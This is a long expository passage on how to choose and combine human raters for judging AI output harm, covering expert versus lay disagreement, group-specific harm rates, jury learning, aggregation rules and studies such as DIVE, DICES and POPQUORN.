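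Their evidence on consistency, which comes from the generalists, is more useful. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Median agreement was 0.05 without written guidelines and 0.75 with them. In another experiment, raters who had only guidelines reached 0.22, while those who also took practice tests with immediate feedback reached 0.80. The results for guidelines alone (0.75 and 0.22) differ so much that the size of these effects is uncertain. But the generalists became more consistent without going to medical school, and the clinicians still held live discussions to resolve their differences. The need for consistency therefore justifies training all raters, but it is a poor reason to prefer clinicians.

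Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. If a rulebook counts an image as biased only when it contains a hate symbol, five well-trained policy raters will agree perfectly while passing images that show demeaning stereotypes.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

If psychiatric training supplied a shared standard, psychiatrists should roughly agree about which AI replies are good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. Four AI models each answered 90 messages from fictional people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then each independently scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

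The experts agreed poorly on every quality they rated. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The statistic can be low even when raters largely agree, if the replies are all similar in quality. But that can't explain why one psychiatrist, Expert A, gave a higher score than another, Expert C, in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%.

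The largest gap was on boundaries, meaning whether a reply was clear about the AI's limitations. On a five-point scale, Expert A's scores averaged 3.82 and Expert C's averaged 2.13. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in interviews that the chatbot had to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional to score high. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy.

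Suppose a developer will release a model only if it averages at least 3 for boundaries. On these replies, the model would pass if Expert A judged it and fail if Expert C did. Averaging the two experts' scores gives 2.97, which falls just short of the threshold and reflects neither expert's standard.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if the evaluator asked a narrower question. All three psychiatrists could presumably agree on whether a reply contains the sentence "I'm an AI, not a professional", but they disagree on whether it has to. Jafari and colleagues found broader differences of outlook behind the scores. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again, and Expert C stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another. All three concerns are sensible,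 and psychiatric training doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning ADHD. The typical distance from the average score was 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD, a modest difference given how much Jafari and colleagues emphasize it. Even so, experts may know less about suicide than the word "expert" suggests. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Clinicians who see a single message and never learn what happened to its author have little opportunity to find out whether their ratings are right.

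The panel was small, with three psychiatrists who all trained in the US. Each scored every reply only once, so it is unknown whether they would have given similar scores a month later. Longer training might also have increased their agreement, as practice with feedback apparently did for Google's generalists. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, and they are probably right about boundaries. Teaching Expert C to apply Expert A's standard would have made the scores more consistent without teaching the panel anything more about patients.

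### When the rulebook and the public disagree

Policy raters have a rulebook to settle such differences, so its contents matter more. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of the DIVE dataset of image ratings, compared policy raters with a varied group of the public. The study used 1,000 AI-generated images from a public contest in which people tried to get unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts, such as "beautiful secretary". Five policy raters had already judged each image. The researchers recruited 630 other people, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and about 32 of them rated each image.

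Rastogi and colleagues report that 25% of the images were safe according to most of the policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters. The two panels differed most over bias. One woman, for example, objected that an image showed Argentinians living a "stereotypically poor life". The policy raters also objected to some violent images that the diverse raters didn't. An evaluator who used either panel alone would have missed images that the other flagged. In an earlier dataset of chatbot conversations, the experts called more items unsafe than the public did, so policy raters aren't reliably stricter or more lenient.

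Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images that had divided the policy raters, so the 25% does not estimate how often the two panels would disagree about ordinary images. Images that all five policy raters had called unsafe made up 44% of the contest's images but only 5.5% of the study's sample. The counting rule also widened the gap. The diverse raters rated how harmful each image was to them and how harmful it would be to other people, and the researchers used the higher score. Every demographic group gave higher average scores for harm to others, so counting only people's own reactions would probably have reduced the number of images the diverse raters failed.

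The policy raters may not have made any mistakes. If the rules don't mention stereotyped secretaries, a rater who approves the picture has applied them correctly, and more training would only make raters reach that verdict more consistently. To get a different verdict, the company would have to change the rules. The raters' backgrounds may also have mattered, but Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about them. The study's results are a good reason to show the public a sample of policy-rated outputs from time to time to check the rules.

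### How copyright law divides the work

American copyright law can use experts without letting them decide everything. *Arnstein v. Porter* (Frank, 1946) concerned a claim that the songwriter Cole Porter had copied another man's tunes. Judge Jerome Frank separated the question of whether Porter had copied at all from the question of whether he had taken too much. Musical experts could help answer the first by analysing similarities between the songs, but the second was a matter for ordinary listeners.

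Fromer and Lemley (2014) explain in *The Audience in Intellectual Property Infringement* that Frank saw copyright as protecting the money a composer could earn from the public's enjoyment of his songs. The question was therefore whether Porter had taken what pleased the public's ears, and trained musicians' impressions were irrelevant to that. Frank did think it proper to keep tone-deaf people off the jury, which is an early example of screening lay raters for the ability a task requires.

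Judge Charles Clark dissented. He doubted that jurors were well suited to the task and feared that lawyers would win them over with slight resemblances and "clever musical tricks". According to GW Law, he thought Frank's approach was backwards and that experts should help with the second question too. Seventy years later, Balganesh (2016), in *The Questionable Origins of the Copyright Infringement Analysis*, called it somewhat counterintuitive that Frank's test leaves improper taking to the jury as purely a question of fact. Deciding how much copying is too much does seem to depend partly on what the law ought to allow.

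A later case shows why an expert's list of differences may not matter. The makers of the children's show *H.R. Pufnstuf* sued McDonald's over its advertising characters. The show's character wore a cummerbund and the McDonald's character wore a diplomat's sash, but the court doubted that an ordinary viewer, let alone a child, would notice the difference.

*Dawson v. Hinshaw* (1990), which Charles Cronin discusses in a commentary, concerned music whose audience might know more than the general public. William Dawson, who had arranged the spiritual "Ezekiel Saw De Wheel" for choirs, sued over a later arrangement by Gilbert Martin. Experts persuaded the trial judge that the two arrangements shared an unusual pattern, theme and organisation. But Dawson lost because the judge, acting as an ordinary lay observer with only the sheet music, couldn't tell whether they were substantially similar.

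The appeals court sent the case back. It said that the work's intended audience should judge similarity, and that this audience might consist mainly of choral directors who choose arrangements by reading the score. The court limited this to audiences with "specialized expertise" relevant to the purchase, which meant knowledge that the public lacked and not just different tastes. Cronin objects that choral directors choose music to please the far larger audience that hears the choir, so the public's reaction also affects what sells.

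An evaluator could use the same rule to decide when the audience should be specialists. If an AI system drafts hospital notes for doctors, the audience are also the subject experts, and lay raters can't tell whether a doctor would be misled. If it generates pop songs, a musicologist's training gives them no special authority on whether the public will mistake the singer for someone famous.

Copyright's division of labour also fits the dispute over David Greene's voice, with forensic experts analysing the recordings and people who know him judging the likeness. An expert finding that two voices have similar acoustic features wouldn't establish impersonation if nobody familiar with Greene recognised him.

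Fromer and Lemley would require both tests throughout intellectual property law. A product would infringe only if experts found it technically similar and it also took customers from the original. That rule would be dangerous for medical advice. If an answer recommends a lethal dose, experts will object but the audience may not, so an evaluator who required both to object would pass the answer. Copyright can let the audience decide because the composer's loss comes from the audience's choices, but a lethal dose will harm the patient whatever the patient thinks of the answer.

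### Knowledge or values

Experts deserve the most deference when something other than their own opinion can prove them wrong. A toxicologist's prediction about a dose can be tested against hospital records, and a forensic analyst's method against recordings whose origin is known. Trained raters who say a reply endorses the user's interpretation can point to the words that do so. Psychiatrists judging which of two replies is more likely to prevent a suicide have much less to check their judgments against, and an evaluator should treat their ratings as informed guesses.

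A policy rater can misapply the policy, and other people who know the rules can show the mistake. But even if the rater makes no mistakes, the harm rate measures only how often outputs contain what the company has chosen to prohibit. That is useful for finding out whether a model follows the company's rules. Reporting it as the share of outputs that "experts" consider harmful would be misleading, because most readers would assume the experts knew something about harm.

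Disagreement among experts is informative if the evaluator finds its cause. Two clinicians who disagree on whether a reply mentions a crisis line can settle the question by rereading the reply. If they disagree on whether the user will call, they need evidence about what users do. If they agree on both points and still give different scores, they are probably weighing the consequences differently, and a third clinician would only add another opinion. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, then reporting the ratings for each outlook. They also point out that patients, carers and community health workers have relevant experience, and that relying only on clinicians gives one profession the power to define a correct reply.

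The dispute about boundaries involves both knowledge and values. Frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't a professional may discourage people from relying on it too much, but they may also drive away people who have nowhere else to turn. Psychiatrists can help estimate how often each would happen. A developer that adopts Expert C's standard accepts driving more people away in order to prevent overreliance, and it should present that as its own choice rather than a medical finding.

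## The case for keeping several populations apart

When two psychiatrists disagree, their average score can reflect neither one's standard. People who think no single population should define harm would publish both scores instead of averaging them. Likewise, they would report a separate harm rate for the public, the people depicted and the policy raters, or show the whole spread of judgments.

One reason to keep populations apart is that disagreement among raters can be informative. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. The raters kept disagreeing as more ratings were collected, and random error couldn't explain all of the disagreement. Questions about what is demeaning leave even more room for honest disagreement. If 40% of raters object to an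 output, a majority label of "safe" hides objections the developer would want to know about.

A single label also hides a choice of values. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of social media comments in which two raters disagreed 36% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. A majority vote settles these disputes in favour of whichever view has more raters, although nobody has argued that that view should win.

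A model can predict the overall average exactly and still be badly wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people prefer a certain answer, and in the second, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall rate of 50% right but misses each group's rate by 60 percentage points. A developer who checked an LLM judge only against the public's overall harm rate could miss an error this large.

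### A rate for each group

The simplest method is to report harm rates by group. The evaluator names the groups before collecting ratings, records which groups each rater belongs to, and has all the groups rate the same outputs. The evaluator then calculates each group's harm rate with a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample.

The choice of groups affects what the evaluator can find. In the DIVE dataset of image ratings, people scored how harmful each image was to them from 0 to 4. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports average scores of 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among white raters, and of 1.08 among women and 0.85 among men. The three generations of raters averaged 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97, so an evaluator who compared raters only by age would have found almost no difference between groups.

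Some differences between raters appear only when the evaluator analyzes traits such as race and gender together. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a chatbot conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely to. Race and ethnicity had no such effect on their own. Putting all Asian women in one group could have cancelled out the two differences.

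The confidence interval matters most for small groups. If 5 of 25 raters object to an output, the measured rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 39%, using the Wilson formula, which suits small samples. Having the same 25 people rate a hundred outputs each would produce 2,500 ratings, but it wouldn't make those people more typical of their group.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends giving each group's rate and interval instead of differences or ratios between groups. This is good advice for harm rates too, because "twice as high" could mean 2% against 1% or 60% against 30%, and a developer would probably respond differently to each.

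An evaluator who doesn't want to choose groups can publish the distribution of scores, such as 70% of raters giving an output 0, 20% giving it 1 and 10% giving it 4. This keeps the strong objections of the last 10% visible. But Gordon and colleagues point out that someone who has to act on a disagreement usually needs to know who disagrees and why, and the distribution doesn't show this.

### Jury learning

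Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning to make the choice of raters explicit. They trained a model on 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people, out of a pool of 17,280. To judge a new comment, the system works as follows:

1. The evaluator specifies the make-up of a jury, usually of twelve. It could have six women and six men, or reserve four seats for members of whatever group the comment is about.
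2. The model predicts how each person in the pool would score the comment, using its text, the person's recorded traits and what the model learned from that person's earlier ratings.
3. The system randomly draws people who fit the seats and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this, 100 times in the main test, to get many juries with the same make-up.
4. The median of the juries' averages is the verdict. The system also shows how often the juries reached different decisions, because two juries with the same make-up can disagree.

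A standard classifier, which gives one answer for everybody, missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about which groups a rater belonged to reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity as well reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from the rater's identity. The standard classifier's error was especially high for Black raters, at 1.12, but the added information reduced it to 0.65.

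Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had, on average, 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white raters. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly ones on which the original raters had also disagreed more than usual.

The more diverse juries probably do not account for the whole 14%, because the comparison also changed the model. The jury system was better than the standard classifier even at predicting the average score of the dataset's own raters, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the juries had the same make-up as those raters. A better test would run both kinds of jury through the same system and count the verdicts that differ.

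Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could pack a jury, deliberately or by accident, and that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. A platform could also blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries. This would help critics identify the choice they object to, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each group gets, and therefore how much weight its views carry.

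### Predicting each person's judgment

If knowing the person helps more than knowing the group, an evaluator could try to predict each person's judgment. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the *PLURIHARMS* benchmark for this. They used an AI model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests to a chatbot, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. They selected 150 of these, mostly from the middle of the range, where people were likely to disagree.

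The raters were 100 Americans from a crowdwork site. Each rated all 150 requests from 0 to 100, imagining that the chatbot would give a helpful and accurate answer. Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic traits, including age, education, politics and experience of online abuse. They also collected 21 psychological measures, covering moral views, personal values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI.

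The traits explained surprisingly little of the variance in the ratings, about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

Traits can be poor predictors of what one person will think of one output and still reveal a gap between groups large enough to affect a release decision. In the earlier invented case, 20% of the public marks 30% of outputs as harmful and everyone else marks 10%. Knowing a rater's group would explain only about 5% of the variance in yes/no judgments, yet one group's harm rate is three times the other's.

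Li and colleagues next tested how well AI models could predict a person's ratings of 50 requests after seeing ratings of the other 100. The table gives the average error of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in points on the 100-point scale.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| The raters' average score for each of the 100 requests | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values, inferred from their 100 ratings | 23.3 |
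| The person's own 100 ratings | 19.6 |

The average scores barely helped. Using the person's own ratings reduced the error by about a quarter, but replacing them with a summary lost much of that benefit. The newer GPT-5 did no better, with an error of 19.5 points. A typical error of 20 points is still large, since it could easily change a rating from "probably fine" to "probably harmful".

This method suits a product that adapts to a user who has already rated many examples. It is less useful for estimating a new model's harm rate, because the evaluator needs a long record from every person and still has to decide whose predicted judgments to count. Li and colleagues also studied requests rather than outputs, so their results don't show how well the method would predict someone's reaction to a cloned voice or a demeaning picture.

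### Four rules for one decision

The main objection to keeping populations apart is that a developer must eventually decide whether to release the model. Any rule that turns several rates into one decision gives some groups more influence than others, so the developer still has to weight the groups. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes between applying such a rule correctly and having the authority to choose it. Reporting separate rates can't settle who has that authority, but it lets critics apply a different rule to the same results.

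Suppose a developer has three versions of a model and can release at most one. Groups A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the public. Under the first three rules, the developer prefers the version with the lowest figure. Under the last, it rejects any version that exceeds 15% in any group.

| | Version X | Version Y | Version Z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's harm rate | 6% | 14% | 18% | |
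| Group B's harm rate | 14% | 8% | 20% | |
| Group C's harm rate | 32% | 24% | 18% | |
| Population average | 10.2% | 13.8% | 18.4% | release X |
| Equal weights | 17.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% | release Y |
| Worst-off group's rate | 32% | 24% | 20% | release Z |
| Cap of 15% for every group | C is over | C is over | all are over | release none |

The population average is the right figure for estimating how often the public will object. But version X has the best average even though group C marks almost a third of that version's outputs as harmful.

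Equal weights give group C more influence, but the result depends on how the evaluator divides people into groups. Wu and Bodhwani warn that splitting a group in two increases its influence even if nobody changes their mind. If the evaluator splits group A into younger and older adults with identical rates, version X's average falls to 14.5% and version Y's to 15%, so the developer would release X instead of Y.

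Judging outputs by the worst-off group protects that group, but it can lead to many more objections overall. If 1,000 people, drawn in proportion to the public, each rated one output, choosing Z over X would prevent about 14 objections from group C and add about 96 from the other two groups. That may be worth it if C's objections concern threats and everyone else's concern bad jokes, but objection rates don't measure how serious the objections are.

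Setting a cap for every group can lead the developer to release nothing, whereas comparing worst-off groups always selects a version, even if all of them are bad. The developer can also set different caps, perhaps with a lower one for the people an output is about. Those people could then block an output but could not approve one that other groups reject. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that no way of averaging is always correct, and that the choice should depend on what the evaluator claims to measure.

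### A veto without fixed groups

These rules all require someone to define the groups in advance. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that lets groups form from people's judgments. Each person ranks several possible answers to the same prompt and marks which are acceptable. People who all find an answer unacceptable can block it if there are enough of them. The lower they all rank the answer, the fewer of them it takes. With four answers, just over a quarter of the raters can block one that they all rank last.

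Dong and colleagues tried this on 319 ethical prompts, each with four AI-written answers. In 50 cases, a majority vote accepted at least one answer that a minority could have vetoed. But in 52 cases the veto let through an answer that fewer than half the raters found acceptable, because the objectors didn't agree enough about which answers were better. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version of the veto that also requires at least half the raters to approve.

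The veto avoids arguments over where one demographic group ends and another begins, but its result depends on which other answers are on the list. If the developer adds a fifth answer that everyone ranks below the disputed one, the share needed to block the disputed answer rises from just over 25% to just over 40%, so a developer could protect a bad answer by adding a worse one. The veto also needs several answers to compare, so it can't be used on an ordinary test set in which raters judge one output at a time.

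### When the worst group is an accident

Dividing raters more finely can reveal a harm that a broad group hides, but it leaves fewer raters in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examined a diabetes dataset in which almost half the groups formed by combining traits had fewer than 25 people. Estimates for such small groups are often far too high or too low by chance.

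Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated how the number and size of groups affect measured inequality between them. They divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and calculated several common measures of inequality, including the highest rate minus the lowest. Every measure was too high on average, even when the groups were truly identical, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

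The worst-off group's rate has the same problem, because chance has probably pushed up the highest of many uncertain estimates. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge one output, and the true harm rate is 10% in every group. A developer will reject the model if any group's measured rate is above 20%.

| Number of groups | Raters in each | Chance of rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | almost 0% |
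| 10 | 100 | about 1% |
| 20 | 50 | 17% |
| 40 | 25 | 74% |

A developer could make a model more likely to pass by reporting only five broad groups, and a critic could make it more likely to fail by insisting on forty, so both should agree on the groups before anyone sees the ratings.

Lum and colleagues correct for chance by calculating how much the groups' rates vary and subtracting the variation that sampling alone would produce. If forty groups of 25 all have a true rate of 10%, sampling alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. When Lum and colleagues applied a version of this correction to a model that predicted incomes, the apparent differences by race and age in how often it correctly identified high earners were no longer statistically significant. The correction improves the estimate of how unequal the groups are overall, but it doesn't identify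 which group is really worst off.

An evaluator can estimate a small group's rate with a statistical model that adjusts it using information from similar groups. This makes the estimates steadier, but the model has to allow for traits that matter only in combination. Otherwise it could hide a real difference, such as the one between South Asian and East Asian women.

The evaluator must also decide who has the burden of proof when a group's objection rate is uncertain. Suppose the cap is 15%. If the developer has to show that the rate is below the cap, the whole 95% interval must fall below 15%, and a single objection among 25 raters fails the model. If critics have to show that the rate is above the cap, they need eight objections. With 200 raters, the developer could prove its case at a measured rate of 10% or less, and critics could prove theirs at 20% or more. Recruiting more raters from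 small groups therefore does more to settle the dispute than leaving those groups out, which would hide the objections of the people whom separate rates are meant to protect.

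## How far the harm rate moves when the raters change

Recruiting more raters from a small group is expensive and worth doing only if the group's harm rate might differ from everyone else's enough to change a decision. Several research teams have measured such differences by showing the same material to different groups. Where their data can be converted to harm rates, replacing one broad demographic group with another usually changes the rate by a few percentage points. Changing the question or the counting rule often has a larger effect.

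### A thousand disputed images

The most detailed evidence comes from the DIVE dataset, which *Whose View of Safety?* describes. The dataset's 637 raters came from the US and UK and were spread almost evenly over 30 groups, each a combination of gender (men or women), generation (Gen Z, millennials, or Gen X and older) and ethnicity (Black, white, Latino, South Asian or East Asian). They judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with its prompt, and each rater saw about 50 of these pairs.

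Raters scored each picture twice from 0 to 4, first for how harmful they found it and then for how harmful they thought other people would find it. To compare two groups, the researchers estimated how often a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other. In this kind of test, a tie counts as half. The result is 0.50 if the groups don't differ, and would be 1.00 if every woman's score were above every man's.

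| | Harm to the rater | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Average score, women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Chance that a woman's score exceeds a man's | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average score, white raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Average score, Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Chance that a Black rater's score exceeds a white rater's | 0.57 | 0.53 |

How large the gap looks depends on the measure. Black raters' average score for harm to themselves was 56% higher than white raters', but individual scores largely overlap, so in 100 random pairings the Black rater would give the higher score only about 57 times, with ties split evenly. The real gap may be a little wider than that, because the researchers compared ratings of pictures on the same topic rather than of the same picture. Differences between the pictures add variation, which pulls the figure towards 50.

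The chance that a Gen Z rater's score exceeded a Gen X rater's was 0.503, a difference so small that it was statistically significant only because there were about 32,000 ratings. The gaps for gender and race shrank by more than half when raters judged harm to other people instead of harm to themselves. The groups apparently agree more about what upsets the public than about what upsets them personally.

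Raters also disagreed a lot within groups. Overall agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers measured each group's cohesion by dividing agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.38 for Gen Z Black raters and 1.29 for Black millennials. The paper concludes that intersecting groups are more cohesive than broad ones. That seems right for younger Black raters, but no other combination's ratio stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. Gen X Latino raters had a ratio of 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders slightly more than with each other. Even among Gen Z Black raters, agreement was only 0.33.

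All of these figures come from pictures that people were likely to disagree about. As in the 2024 study by Rastogi and colleagues, the researchers took them from the contest for unsafe images and favoured those that had divided earlier judges. Each pair already had six verdicts, one from the contestant who submitted it and five from policy raters. For 53% of the chosen pairs, between two and four of the six verdicts were "unsafe", and for another 37% only the contestant had objected. Groups differ little over pictures that are obviously safe or obviously harmful, such as a teapot or a beheading, so the gaps on ordinary outputs are probably smaller, though DIVE can't show by how much.

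The paper also compares its raters with the judges that developers more often use. By majority vote, policy raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe. Two automatic image filters, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34%. All three judges gave the same verdict on only 60% of the pairs, so similar harm rates can come from flagging different outputs. All three passed many pictures that the diverse raters considered biased, which fits the 2024 comparison of policy raters with the public.

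To test whether a language model could imitate each group, the researchers gave the rating task to a small version of Google's Gemma. The rank correlation between its scores and people's was about 0.02, which is close to zero. When the prompt named a demographic group whose view Gemma should take, the correlation rose to about 0.23. The demographic information may not have caused that rise, because of the prompts printed in the paper, only the demographic version explains that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe. Without that explanation, a model will do poorly whichever group it is imitating, since nothing in the prompt shows which end of the scale is bad.

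### Ratings of chatbot replies

A large study of text found a gender gap but no racial gap in perceived toxicity. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed 1,095 people in the US and Germany a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender, many of them hostile. The model had no safety filtering, so that raters would see some bad replies. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (whether the reply took account of the user's feelings).

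Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so it is a difference in odds, not in the harm rate. The odds are the chance that someone calls a reply toxic divided by the chance that they don't. If 30% of women call a reply toxic, their odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Men's odds are then 0.82 × 0.43 = 0.35, which corresponds to 26% of men, a gap of 4 percentage points.

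Ali and colleagues found no clear difference in toxicity ratings between Black and white raters, liberals and conservatives, Germans and Americans, or age groups. For emotional awareness, however, Black raters had 44% higher odds than white raters of giving a higher rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

The researchers then trained seven open models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on white raters' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black raters'. These results are roughly what you would expect from the ratings. Conservatives and Black raters had rated emotional awareness more generously, so models trained on their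 ratings probably received less correction.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models. Although it agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 replies, its use makes "higher emotional awareness" harder to interpret. If the judge rates emotional awareness much as white liberals would, models trained on white or liberal raters will score higher even if other readers wouldn't think they were better.

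Toxicity depended more on how Ali and colleagues processed the ratings than on the raters' gender. The table compares the models before and after training.

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, on a five-point scale | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Every rating, reduced to yes or no | −0.198 |
| The majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
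| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Replacing the full set of ratings with majority votes lowered performance by 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of replies, and majority voting seems to lose useful information about how strongly they objected. Averaging also leaves one label per reply, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Part of the loss may still come from having less data, since each reply had about three ratings and a majority vote discards two-thirds of the labels.

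### Earlier studies and their different gaps

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studied chatbot conversations before some of the same researchers turned to images. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced panel, 104 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, covering harms such as unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rating counted as unsafe. By this rule, 33% of the ratings were unsafe.

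*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 60 percentage points, and the paper presents the conversation as an illustration, not a typical case. Across the whole dataset, neither race alone nor gender alone made a clear difference. The largest differences were between rounds of data collection, which used mostly different raters and, in the last round, different conversations.

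In 2021, Deepak Kumar and colleagues collected toxicity ratings from 17,280 people, a much larger set that Gordon and colleagues later used to build their juries. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a comment toxic, while people who often saw toxic content aimed at others were less likely to. In PluriHarms, by contrast, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings. Perhaps people become less sensitive to abuse when they see it but not when they suffer it, but evaluators can't assume that every kind of exposure makes raters stricter.

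Pei and Jurgens (2023) created the POPQUORN dataset in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. For part of it, 262 people, chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race, rated how offensive they found 1,500 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most there. Black raters scored the comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters and 0.59 higher than Hispanic raters. Men and women didn't differ significantly, but non-binary raters scored comments 0.24 lower than men. Raters in their early sixties scored 0.31 higher than the youngest adults.

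These gaps are less certain than the paper's very small p-values suggest. Each person rated 50 comments, and the statistical model accounted for differences between comments but not between individual raters. It therefore treated 50 scores from one person much like one score from each of 50 people. If a few of the raters in their early sixties happened to be unusually strict, their strictness could appear in the results as an effect of age.

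Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with an older set of scores for the same comments. White raters' scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the older ones, and Black and Asian raters' about 0.4, so they suggest that white people had probably produced the older scores. The gap could also come from the number of raters in each group. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a panel that mirrors the US population, only about one of the nine would come from a Black rater. One person's rating is noisier than the average of five or six white raters' ratings, so it would correlate less well with almost any other set of scores.

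The studies disagree about which groups differ:

| Study | Material | Women compared with men | Black raters compared with white raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Disputed AI images | Higher harm scores | Higher harm scores |
| Ali and colleagues | Chatbot replies about gender | Higher toxicity ratings | No clear difference in toxicity |
| DICES | Provocative chatbot conversations | No clear difference overall | No clear difference overall |
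| POPQUORN | Mostly borderline Reddit comments | No clear difference | Higher offensiveness ratings |

Groups may differ most over material about themselves. Ali and colleagues used only prompts about gender and found a gender gap in toxicity ratings but no racial gap. DIVE found both gaps, and its prompts mention Black people disproportionately often and women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic. Four datasets are too few to settle this, especially as they used different scales and kinds of material. If the pattern is real, a group's average rating over a mixed test set will understate how much the group differs from other raters on outputs about that group.

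### Why traits predict so little about one person

Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment is the main evidence against the view that demographics matter. They took 111,780 ratings from 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' raters and trained three models to predict whether a given person would call a given comment toxic. The first learned each rater's habits from that person's other ratings. The second also had a component shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The third replaced these demographic groups with random groups of the same sizes.

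Models using real demographic groups did no better than those using random ones. For women's ratings, the three models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, and the differences between models were not statistically significant for any group.

Every rater in this experiment had supplied at least 20 ratings, so the first model already had a record of each person's judgments. If being a woman makes someone slightly stricter, her past ratings already reflect that. The experiment therefore shows that traits add little to what a model can learn from a person's past ratings, but they could still help predict the ratings of someone with no past ratings.

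In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 to predict individual people's ratings in five datasets, including DICES and the offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, whose two creators were on the team. When the model rated new texts for people in its training data, adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. Adding an ID number for each person improved them much more, and combining the two was no better than using the ID alone. For people who weren't in the training data, demographic traits barely helped.

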